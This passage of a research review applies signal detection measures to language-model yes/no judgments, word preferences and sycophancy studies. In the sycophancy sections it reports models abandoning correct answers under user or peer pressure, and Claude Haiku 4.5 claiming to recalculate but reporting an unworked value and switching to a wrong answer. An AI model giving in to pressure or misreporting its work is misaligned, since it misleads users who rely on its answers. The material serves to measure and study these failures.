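The study also tested whether the models adjusted their answers by the right amount when the stated percentage changed. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that an AI wrote a text equal the prior odds times a factor that depends on the text. The prior odds are 1 to 4 at 20 percent and 4 to 1 at 80 percent, so going from 20 to 80 percent should multiply the odds for every text by 16. This is an increase of ln 16, or 2.77, in the log odds.

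The base models' log-odds shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, while OLMo 3 Think stayed at 1.21. If a text contained no information about its author, its probability of being by an AI should go from 20 to 80 percent. A shift of 0.18 centred on one half would take it from 48 to 52 percent, and a shift of 10.93 would take it from 0.4 to 99.6 percent.

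The post-trained models also gave much more varied scores to texts of the same class, so some of this overuse reflects more extreme probabilities in general. When the sentence gave the human share first, Gemma 3 4B's shift after post-training dropped from 10.65 to 5.61. After post-training, the shift also varied far more between texts than it did in the base models, so the sentence no longer acted as a simple change of criterion.

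J is a poor measure of whether a model uses a base rate well. Suppose a judge with a d′ of 1 is told correctly that 80 percent of the texts are by an AI. To maximize accuracy, the judge should lower c from 0 to −1.39. Accuracy then rises from 69 to 81 percent, but J falls from 0.38 to 0.16, so a judge who ignored the base rate would have more than twice the J.

### Does temperature shift the criterion?

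At a low temperature, a model almost always chooses its most probable word, and raising the temperature makes it choose less probable words more often. Before collecting data, Cacioli predicted that changing the temperature would shift the criterion but leave discriminability the same. He tested this on 8,000 factual questions with three models at seven temperatures, which produced 168,000 answers.

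Raising the temperature changed both the criterion and discriminability. The AUC, which here measures how well the probability of an answer separates right answers from wrong ones, rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures. Cacioli had set a limit of 0.016 for calling it constant. The models also answered fewer questions correctly as the temperature rose. The base version of Llama 3 fell from 59.2 to 33.6 percent correct on one of the two question sets.

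These results are compatible because Cacioli's cases are answers that the model has just produced, so a new temperature gives him a new set of cases. In a psychology experiment, the picture a person is shown stays the same when they become readier to say yes. A high AUC in Cacioli's tests means that the wrong answers are easy to recognise by their low probability, not that the model knows more.

With a fixed set of yes/no questions, temperature would act differently. A higher temperature adds guessing by pulling the rates of yes for both yes-cases and no-cases toward one half. If L is the log-odds of yes at a temperature of 1, the probability of yes at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T)). If L is 2 for every yes-case and −1 for every no-case, J is 0.61 at a temperature of 1, 0.86 at 0.5 and 0.35 at 2. Ranking the cases by their probability of yes gives the same order at every temperature.

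Cacioli also compared the base version of Llama 3 with its post-trained version and concluded that post-training had mainly shifted the criterion. At a temperature of 1, d_a was similar for the two models (1.45 for the base model and 1.39 for the post-trained one), while c differed by 0.48. But at a temperature of 0.1, d_a was 1.03 for the base model and 1.43 for the post-trained one. The AUC, in contrast, was higher for the base model at both temperatures (0.84 against 0.77 at a temperature of 1). The AUC is the safer measure here because d_a assumes normally distributed evidence, and the post-trained model's evidence didn't fit that assumption well.

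How Cacioli chose the wrong answers mattered even more. When he compared the model's own mistakes with correct answers it hadn't worded itself, d_a was about 0 in most conditions. With random wrong answers, it was 1.7 to 3.4. The models often assigned higher probability to their own mistakes than to a correct answer in someone else's words. The study covers only small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the scoring missed about 30 percent of the correct answers, so the absolute values are less reliable than the comparisons.

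### What J alone would have shown

Cacioli's study has no yes-cases or no-cases in the usual sense, so we can't calculate J for it, but we can calculate J or at least put bounds on it for the other three. We calculated J for the refusal prompts from the average d′ and c, so it may not exactly equal the average J. FLIPACT has equal numbers of yes-cases and no-cases, so its J is twice the accuracy minus 1.

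| Comparison | J | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and most detailed refusal prompts | 0.70 and 0.74 | d′ of 2.36 and 2.41, no significant difference |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-32B on FLIPACT | 0.24 and 0.38 | d′ of about 1.0 for both |
| Four models before and after learning from steered copies | 0.18–0.30 and 0.22–0.40 | No significant change in slope |
| The same four before and after training on right answers | 0.18–0.30 and 0.56–0.66 | Slope up by about 0.5 to 1.2 |
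| Base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus on negated statements | Within 0.03 of 0 for both | d′ of 0.80 and −0.88 |

J would correctly have shown that training on right answers helped. But it would also have shown some improvement for the detailed prompts and the steered copies, and ranked Qwen3-32B well above Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B said yes on 31 percent of yes-cases and 7 percent of no-cases, and Qwen3-32B on 69 and 31 percent. Under signal detection theory, the two models differ only in their criterion, meaning how readily they say yes. Under the mixture model, the evidence settled more of Qwen3-32B's answers, so J ranks the two correctly.

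J alone would have missed the most where a model gave almost every item the same answer. Both base models called nearly all the negated statements false, so J couldn't show that one ranked them in the right order and the other in the wrong order. Similarly, in a pilot for the authorship study, Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 16 percent of the AI chat messages AI, including its own, so its J couldn't be above 0.16. But its confidence ratings gave an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. If the underlying distributions were normal with equal spread, a better cutoff would allow a J of about 0.27 to 0.64.

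Tests on other benchmarks give some evidence about which reading of J to prefer for the models that learned from steered copies. Dong and colleagues calculated the AUC from answer probabilities on five of these benchmarks, and it changed by less than 0.02 for every model. Balanced accuracy rose by up to about 5 percentage points where the two Qwen models had started out too reluctant to act. On the When2Tool benchmark, where the Mistral model was already catching nearly every yes-case, its balanced accuracy fell by about 10 points, which lowers J by about 0.2. The same training therefore raised J on some tests and lowered it on others, while the models' ability to rank the cases barely changed.

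## Do language models prefer the word yes or the word no?

On the FLIPACT questions about humidifiers and other tools, most models answered yes too rarely. Such a model may require strong evidence before it approves of using a tool, or it may favour the word "no" regardless of the question. Researchers can't tell these tendencies apart with only one wording of each question, because both raise the measured criterion, c.

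Asking the opposite question distinguishes a model that prefers the word "no" from one that needs strong evidence to call an action wrong. Suppose a model reads short stories about people's actions and answers "Was it wrong?" about each one. A model that needs strong evidence says no to most of these questions, but yes to most of them when the question is changed to "Was it acceptable?" A model that prefers the word "no" often says no to both.

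Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, use this to measure the word preference. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of the two questions about each story, so its two yes-rates add up to 1. Their measure, β, is the difference from 1:

β = P(yes to "Was it wrong?") + P(yes to "Was it acceptable?") − 1

β is 1 for a model that always says yes and −1 for one that always says no. Here are two imaginary models:

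| | Yes to "Was it wrong?" | Yes to "Was it acceptable?" | β | Share judged wrong, averaged over both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow to condemn** | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Prefers "no"** | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Someone who asked only "Was it wrong?" would conclude that both models condemn 20 percent of the actions, while someone who asked only "Was it acceptable?" would conclude that the second model condemns 60 percent. The second model's preference for "no" lowers both of its yes-rates by 20 percentage points, which makes the first estimate too low and the second too high by the same amount. The average of the two estimates, 40 percent, is therefore correct.

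This works only if the two wordings are true opposites. A person who thinks an action was slightly rude may sincerely answer "no" both when asked if it was wrong and when asked if it was acceptable, which pushes β below 0 even if the person has no preference for the word "no".

### Reversing the tool questions

Dong and colleagues asked 16 models three reversed versions of the FLIPACT question: whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, and whether it is a mistake. A no now meant that the person should use the tool. If a model judges only the evidence, its crossing point, τ, should be the same as before. A preference for "no" raises τ on the original question and lowers it on the reversed ones, so

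τ(original) = τ_d + b

τ(reversed) = τ_d − b

where τ_d is the evidence the model requires and b is its preference for "no". For Qwen3.5-9B, the crossing points were about +3.4 and −2.7. Half their sum gives a τ_d of 0.3, and half their difference gives a b of 3.0. This model looked very reluctant to approve of tools, but nearly all of that reluctance was a preference for "no".

The same was true of Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-4-32B. The right answer was yes half the time in both versions, but these four models answered yes to 15 to 20 percent of the original questions and, with one exception, to 9 to 26 percent of the reversed ones. Without that exception, their β is roughly between −0.5 and −0.8.

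The other 12 models still required too much evidence after this correction, though the result is clearer for some than others. Phi-4, for example, answered yes to 36 percent of the original questions and to most of the reversed ones, so its answers consistently went against using the tools. For Qwen3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the reversed answers didn't give a usable curve.

Rewording the question without reversing it would not have revealed the word preference. Dong and colleagues also asked whether the tool was "appropriate" or "the right tool", among other versions, and at least 15 of the 16 models looked reluctant for each wording. As a check, they also applied the calculation to JEV, which returns a probability instead of text and so cannot prefer one answer word. As expected, its b was close to 0.

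### Where averaging fails

Averaging the two wordings cancels a word preference only if the preference changes both yes-rates by the same amount. The changes can differ because a yes-rate can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose a model would call an action wrong 10 percent of the time without a word preference, but it has a preference for "no" that would lower each yes-rate by 0.20. The yes-rate for "acceptable" falls from 0.90 to 0.70, but the yes-rate for "wrong" can fall only from 0.10 to 0. Averaging the two wordings then gives an estimate of 15 percent instead of 10. β is also too close to 0, at −0.30 instead of −0.40.

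Averaging J over the two wordings doesn't necessarily remove the effect of the preference either. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2, and its preference for "no" puts c at 1 when we ask whether a picture contains a glove. When we ask whether the picture is free of gloves, the same preference makes the model more likely to report a glove, which puts c at −1. J is 0.48 for both wordings, so the average is also 0.48, whereas J would be 0.68 without the preference. Calculating d′ separately for each wording still gives 2. If the model's answers followed Peirce's mixture instead, the preference wouldn't change J.

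### Agreement and disagreement in three languages

People often agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tests five models for it, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks based on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two options, A and B, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether A was right, whether the model agreed that A was right, and whether the model disagreed.

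The paper concludes that in English the models lean toward "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, and that German and Polish show no clear pattern. In English, changing the neutral question into a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to B by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

However, the evidence from the "disagree" version depends on a questionable comparison. A no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is option A, yet the paper compares the number of these noes with how often the model chose B on the neutral question. Compared with A, the noes fell in all five models. We can also calculate β from the paper's English counts by adding the yes-rates for "agree" and "disagree" and subtracting 1:

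| Model | Chose B, neutral question | No to "agree" (means B) | Yes to "disagree" (means B) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 33% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 58% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 25% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 62% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 58% | 57% | −0.02 |

By this measure, four of the models lean toward "yes", and GPT-4o leans toward neither word. β ranges from −0.15 to +0.34 in German and from +0.07 to +0.62 in Polish.

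In all five English rows, the models' answers shift toward B under both wordings. The models may have become stricter about accepting a description, such as "valid", when the question named only that description. Or they may have chosen A too often on the neutral question, which always listed A first. The study used one prompt per condition, so it can't separate these explanations.

### Word, position and verdict

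*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. To control for the order of the options, half of the prompts listed "yes" first and half listed "no" first. Unlike J, β can be calculated without agreed right answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the β furthest from zero. With "yes" listed first, β was −0.91, so the two yes-rates added up to 0.09. The average over both orders is −0.70, which is the part due to the word. The remaining −0.21 is a preference for whichever option comes last, so β would be −0.49 with "no" listed first. Some of this model's replies couldn't be decoded, which makes the exact figures less certain.

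Answering yes also affirms whatever the question asks about, so a model could favour affirming without favouring the word "yes". To test this, the study replaced yes and no with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for which verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no word preference on the yes/no questions (−0.03), but with letters it favoured the affirming verdict by 0.42, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible preference. The effect also appeared with numerals and symbols. Perhaps a bias towards affirming and a bias against the word "yes" cancel out on ordinary yes/no questions, or perhaps the bias towards affirming appears only with neutral labels. A β near 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that other answer formats are free of bias.

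β also depends on how difficult the cases are for the model. The study measured how strongly each model favoured one of the two courses of action, θ, with separate ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. It then fitted the probability of choosing that course as

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where m is the push from the answer word and s is how gradually the choice changes with θ. The sign before m is plus when "yes" stands for that course and minus when "no" does, so β is the first probability minus the second. With m at −0.4 and s at 0.3, β is −0.58 for a dilemma on which the model is evenly split (θ = 0) and −0.15 for one on which it strongly favours one course (θ = 0.9). The preference itself is the same in both.

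This may help explain why Huang and Zhang found no β further than 0.066 from 0 when they gave recent models 240 moral stories. The models had firm views on most of the stories, and they had already given an answer earlier in the conversation. (Pressure from a user can shift β, as the next section explains.)

More reasoning often weakened the preference, but not always. It moved β toward 0 by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But for GPT-5.4-mini, β rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 with some reasoning requested, then fell to 0.11 when more was requested.

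Researchers can also avoid yes/no answers. In another part of the study, the models wrote their decisions in their own words and a second model recorded them. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3 percent of the decisions and never recorded opposite decisions for the same response.

### People lean toward yes, but models vary

Psychologists have two explanations for why people say yes too often. People may want to please the person asking, or they may have heard "yes" more often than "no". Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, reasoned that language models could help test the second explanation, because they learn from patterns in text. If those patterns are enough to produce a yes-bias, the models should have one too.

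Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open models from four families on two sets of questions, each with correct answers split evenly between yes and no. One set asked about general knowledge, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" The other asked about a short description, such as whether Chao is helping Yan if he is making Yan's job easier. Without instructions or examples, all four families leaned toward "yes" on the general-knowledge questions, but three leaned toward "no" on the descriptions. Adding an instruction and two solved examples also reversed the bias in some cases. Bhatt and Ivanova take these inconsistent results as a sign that the human yes-bias has mainly social causes. The evidence is indirect, since written text may not contain the same mix of yes and no as the speech people grow up with.

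Their questions had no reversed versions, so leaning toward "yes" could mean either a preference for the word or a low threshold for evidence. To correct the bias, they first measured how likely each model was to produce "yes" or "no" with no question at all, and subtracted this preference from its scores. The correction overshot in three of four conditions and removed only about half of the bias in the other. A second correction, based on the model's average preference on other questions from the same set, removed nearly all of the bias and raised average accuracy slightly in every condition. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from the questions and the prompt, not from a fixed preference for a word. But the second correction assumes equal numbers of yes-cases and no-cases. On a set made up mostly of yes-cases, it would remove some correct yes answers.

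Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) found a more uniform preference in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They asked eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5, about moral stories in six languages, using opposite words such as "wrong" and "right". On plain questions, the models preferred "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. Their measure of this preference is half of β and averaged −0.11, so β averaged −0.22. The size of the preference depended mostly on the particular combination of model and language, so neither alone predicted it well.

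They also let the models begin with yes or no and then complete the sentence. A rule that took yes to affirm the word in the question disagreed with the rest of the sentence in 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 percent of replies to negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The measured preference also changed direction in 19 of the 48 combinations. These reversals don't show that the models had begun to prefer the other word, because yes and no often meant something different after a negative question.

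### Leaning toward a verdict

A model may also favour one conclusion, whether "yes" or "no" expresses it. For example, a model that tends to believe people says "yes" to "Is this statement honest?" and "no" to "Is this statement a lie?", so its β can be 0 on a test that asks both questions. If the test asks only one of them, the model appears to prefer "yes" or "no".

Truth-bias is the tendency to judge statements true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) examines it in eight models that made 4,800 judgments. Models trained to reason before answering judged statements true less often than other models did, but more often than people did. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 did well on true statements and poorly on deceptive ones. If "true" counts as yes, these three models had high sensitivity and low specificity.

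*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites average truth-bias rates of 59.3 percent for reasoning models and 71.0 percent for other models, apparently from the same comparison. These are yes-rates, and J can't be calculated from a yes-rate alone. If half of the statements were true, J could be as high as 0.81 at a yes-rate of 59.3 percent and 0.58 at 71.0 percent. But J could also be 0 at either rate if the model accepted statements at random.

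*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports the opposite leaning, toward no. Claude Haiku rejected 60 percent of the valid claims at the simplest of three levels of causal reasoning, so its sensitivity was at most 0.40. J is sensitivity minus the share of invalid claims accepted, so it could reach 0.40 only if the model accepted no invalid claims. If the model accepted 10 percent of them, J would be at most 0.30, and if it accepted 40 percent, J would be at most 0.

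Chang also tested an audit that checks, without access to the right answers, whether a model's answer follows from its own reasoning. The audit made the models' judgments more useful and safer without retraining. Chang therefore attributes much of the failure to how models give their answers under pressure rather than to a lack of causal knowledge.

Models that grade other models' work often accept too much. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then graded one another's feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid. Most graders accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A specificity below 0.25 keeps J below 0.25, however high the sensitivity.

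The table compares a grader at exactly these two limits with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with a "minority veto", which rejects feedback when at least 4 of the 14 graders call it invalid.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the limits above** | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| **Minority veto** | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1.20 |

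If signal detection theory applies, Gemini 2.5 Pro is no better at telling valid from invalid feedback than the grader at the limits, and its J is higher because it accepts feedback less readily. The graders chose between "valid" and "invalid", so a bias toward the word "yes" can't explain their leniency, though a bias toward the word "valid" might. Reversing the question could test for that.

Jain and colleagues prefer the minority veto to a single grader because they want to estimate what share of a model's feedback is valid. With the rates above, the veto would accept about 93.5 percent of the feedback, close to the true 92.5 percent, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. Gemini 2.5 Pro would accept only about 81 percent, despite its higher J.

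They also correct the estimate using the graders' known error rates. The share of feedback that a grader accepts is g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × false-positive rate, where g is the share that is really valid. Solving for g gives

g = (share accepted − false-positive rate) / J

When J is small, this division magnifies errors. At a J of 0.21, an error of 1 percentage point in the share accepted becomes an error of nearly 5 points in g. Jain and colleagues kept the largest error to 1.2 points by fitting all the graders together and using human labels for five of the models.

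### Is there a general yes-bias?

These measurements don't support a general yes-bias in language models. The most consistent word preference is for "no", which recent models show on plain moral questions, though its size varies with the model and language. On logical inferences, Hasan and colleagues found strong leanings in both directions, including among current reasoning models. The lenient graders and the sceptical Claude Haiku may not have had a word preference, since neither was tested with a reversed question.

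A correction for yes-bias taken from one test could therefore worsen the results of another. To find out whether a model prefers yes or no on a given task, researchers need to ask that task's questions in both directions and report the two yes-rates separately.

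## How can sycophancy be told apart from a response to evidence?

The wording of a question can push a model toward yes or no, and so can the user's apparent opinion. Someone who writes "I'm fairly sure this clause is void. Is it valid?" has told the model which answer they expect. A model is sycophantic when its answer moves toward what the user appears to believe or want by more than the user's statement justifies as evidence. Sycophancy is hard to measure because a user's opinion is often evidence about the right answer. If a model changes its answer about a dose when a pharmacist disagrees, the change may be sycophancy or a reasonable response to the pharmacist's knowledge.

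### Crossing the truth with the user's view

We can measure how much the user's view affects a model's answers by varying that view separately from the right answer, just as the crossed design varied the prior separately from the evidence. Suppose each user says whether they believe a statement, then asks a model whether it is true. The table shows how often the model answers yes. These numbers and the arithmetic after them are illustrative and don't come from a published study.

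| | User says it is true | User says it is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement is true** | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| **Statement is false** | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The truth changes the yes-rate by 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 when the user says "true" and by 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 when the user says "false", an average of 0.40. The user's view changes the yes-rate by 0.40 for true statements and by 0.50 for false ones, an average of 0.45. So this model's answers depend slightly more on the user's view than on the truth.

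Its J depends on q, the share of cases in which the user is right. If q is the same for true and false statements, the identity from the section on priors gives J = 0.40 + 0.45(2q − 1).

| How often the user is right | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 80 percent of the time | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
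| Always | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The model would seem unable to tell true statements from false ones if the imaginary users were always wrong, and very good at it if they were always right. Unless we vary the user's view, we can't interpret J, because we don't know how much of it comes from agreement with the user.

It also helps to ask each question without a user's opinion. Suppose the model then says yes to 85 percent of the true statements and 20 percent of the false ones. Adding a correct opinion raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points on both kinds of statement, while adding a wrong one lowers it by 30 points on true statements and 40 on false ones. The gains are smaller partly because the model was already right most of the time and had little room to improve.

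### Corrections and capitulations

Many studies of sycophancy report a flip rate, the share of questions on which a model changes its answer after the user pushes back. If two models each get 80 of 100 yes/no questions right, on a test where half the correct answers are yes, and each then changes 20 answers, both have a flip rate of 20 percent. But if one changes its 20 wrong answers, its J rises from 0.60 to 1, while if the other changes 20 right answers, its J falls to 0.20.

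Huang and Zhang, whose measure β we used for word preferences, studied what contributes to a flip rate, using about 760,000 replayed conversations and eleven recent models. Each replay contained a question, an answer (usually the model's own), and one line from the user, followed by a request to answer again. A control repeated the same conversation without the user's line. Subtracting the control's flip rate matters because some models change their answers when simply asked again, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did up to 26 percent of the time on long arithmetic problems.

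The user's line either stated an opinion, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong", or disputed the model's answer, such as "I don't think your answer is right." Each of the 240 short moral stories had two possible verdicts, so the two lines imply the same thing, but they affected the models very differently. The table shows how many percentage points each line added to the rate at which four of the models changed their verdict.

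| Model | "Fairly confident" opinion | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the average rank correlation between responses to opinions and responses to disputes was −0.01, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.21. Different opinion lines ranked the models similarly (0.82), as did different disputes (0.88), so the mismatch between the two rankings isn't just noise. The two rankings also differed with 80 new stories and reworded lines. A ranking of models by sycophancy therefore depends on whether the test's users state an opinion or only object. The eleventh model, GPT-6 Astra, hardly responded to either and changed its first answer in 2 of 24,000 replays.

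The models gave these verdicts at the end of a free reply. When they had to answer yes or no, the correlation between opinions and disputes rose to 0.65, but the pushback also made them say "no" more often. β moved clearly toward "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and line, and toward "yes" in 9. The largest shift was −0.26, for Sonnet 4.6 when the user was "certain". A test that asked only "Was it wrong?" would record half of this shift, about 13 percentage points, as a change of moral verdict. When Huang and Zhang counted only the wording in which changing the verdict meant saying "yes", the correlation fell to 0.34. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore come from a shared drift toward "no".

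Because the moral stories have no agreed right answers, Huang and Zhang used arithmetic to distinguish correcting an error from giving in. Six models followed two counters through a series of rounds and said whether the final value was above or below a threshold. Sonnet 4.6 responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. It wrote out calculations in 15 percent of replies in the control and in 70 to 91 percent after four of the six civil pushback lines. Of the replies with calculations, 85 to 94 percent ended on the right answer. After the "fairly confident" opinion, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones.

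Haiku 4.5 changed right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones after the same line. When it showed no calculation, it changed its answer 98 percent of the time. In one case, the true value was 87, the threshold was 93.5 and the model had correctly answered "smaller". After the user disagreed, Haiku wrote that it would recalculate, but it reported a value of 94 without showing a new calculation and switched to "larger".

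Both models would have substantial flip rates, but only Haiku was mostly capitulating. The user's line gave Sonnet 4.6 no new information about the counters, but it seems to have prompted the model to check, and the new answer came from the calculation.

Showing the work can also make a model less likely to give up a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's own answer with either a worked solution that contained an error or only the wrong value and verdict. Two disputes increased how often the model gave up the wrong answer, but the increases were 29 and 41 points smaller when it saw the worked solution. These results come from one kind of arithmetic problem, so the two models might behave differently on others.

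### Measures that score both directions

A better score measures both how often a model accepts correct suggestions and how often it resists wrong ones. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, calls the ability to do both correction selectivity. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice questions in eight subject areas and applies three kinds of pressure, in which the user expresses doubt, cites an authority or suggests a wrong answer. Seven widely used assistants varied substantially, and those more willing to change their answers weren't necessarily more selective. The 600 questions share 272 basic question texts, so they provide less independent evidence than 600 unrelated questions would.

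In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, without giving reasons. They measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer when this cue was right (the beneficial compliance rate) and how often it abandoned a right answer when the cue was wrong (the harmful compliance rate). The ratio of the first rate to the second, A, is above 1 if the model follows right cues more often than wrong ones.

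On factual questions, the average rates were 40.2 and 31.8 percent, and A averaged 1.58. On moral questions, the average rates were 36.8 and 37.1 percent, and A averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models lose the ability to tell helpful from harmful pressure when they make moral judgments.

The moral result has a simpler explanation. Before any cue, the models' average accuracy on the moral questions was 50.3 percent. With two options and equal classes, that gives a J of about 0.01, so their answers had almost no relation to the labels. Which answers counted as right was therefore practically random, and the two compliance rates would be about equal however the models treated the cues. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6 percent, so the labels or the question format are worth checking. Kim and Flanigan repeated part of their analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models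 agreed, but this doesn't help if the models agree on answers that are unrelated to the labels.

The factual results are more informative. We can convert them into the two effects from the crossed design, but only if we assume that a cue never moves a model away from an answer the cue supports. As with priors, the effect of the cue is the accuracy with right cues minus the accuracy with wrong cues, and the effect of the truth is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1.

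| Model | Accuracy, cue right | Accuracy, cue wrong | Effect of truth | Effect of cue | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 3.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

The truth had almost no effect on the small Llama model's answers and the cue had a very large effect, yet the model scores as more selective than Qwen3-14B on A. Because A is a ratio, it can be the same for a model that rarely follows either kind of cue and one that usually follows both. Reporting the rate for each kind of cue separately avoids this problem.

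Kim and Flanigan also told the models to judge independently of what other people think. This raised the average A on factual questions from 1.59 to 1.95, so a simple instruction can make models somewhat more selective. Asking them to reason step by step lowered A from 1.58 to 1.18.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured the same two directions with simulated peers instead of users. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six peers and then answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

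When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the share of right answers that the models changed rose by 47.3 percentage points, from 15.6 to 62.9 percent. When all six gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose by only 18.8 points, from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

Part of this difference comes from the baseline, where the right answer already led each wrong answer by two votes. Moving to six right votes increased that lead by four, whereas moving to six wrong votes turned it into a deficit of six, a swing of eight. The rates are much closer, at 62.9 and 51.5 percent, if we compare only the conditions in which all peers agreed. Qu and colleagues also point out that the two rates come from different questions. The models got the second set wrong at first, so those questions were probably harder.

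Another of their results concerns questions the models initially got wrong. When all the peers agreed on a different answer, the models switched to it 56.8 percent of the time if it was also wrong and 51.5 percent of the time if it was right. Because these rates are similar, the result supports the claim that the models weren't checking their peers' answers, but not the claim that wrong answers are inherently more persuasive.

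Qu and colleagues then asked the models to reconsider after the second answer. When the peers were all wrong, this reduced the share of abandoned right answers from 63.9 to 41.2 percent. But when the peers were all right, it also reduced the share of corrected wrong answers, from 52.7 to 33.4 percent. Reflection mostly returned the models to their first answer.

### Training that also suppresses justified updating

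Training a model to resist users can have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models and four sets of questions. If a model's first answer was right, the user replied, "I think the answer is [a wrong answer]. Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right answer. In a third condition, the user presented the same note as their own belief.

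| Model | Abandons a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a note | Corrects it when the user states the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models used the note less when it came from the user. If sycophancy were the main reason they used it, we would expect them to use it more when it came from the user.

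Ma and colleagues then trained each model to prefer replies that kept the right answer under pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, it also reduced the use of notes in at least one of the two forms. On a fact-checking dataset, for example, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often. On arithmetic problems, training the same model to use notes increased corrections by 15.0 points and yielding by 11.7.

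The trade-off doesn't always occur. On questions about little-known people and things, training Llama-3.1-8B against pressure reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased corrections by about 10. In some of the nine cases that count as trade-offs, the loss was only 1 to 3 points. Training on both goals together worked on three of the four datasets for Llama-3.1-8B, but on only one for Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded even before training.

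The two tests also differ in that the pressure always pointed to a wrong answer, while the notes always pointed to a right one. A model that changed its answer every time would therefore look perfectly responsive to evidence. Telling sycophancy apart from a response to evidence would also require cases where the user is right but offers no support, and cases where the notes are misleading.

### When the user's opinion is evidence

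All of these scores count a change toward a wrong answer as a failure, but following a user who turns out to be wrong can be reasonable. Suppose users are right 80 percent of the time on one kind of yes/no question, and their errors are unrelated to the model's. By Bayes' rule, a user's "yes" should multiply the odds of yes by 0.80/0.20, or 4. A model that put the probability of yes at 30 percent should raise it to 63 percent and change its answer. If users are right only 55 percent of the time, the model should raise it to 34 percent and keep its answer.

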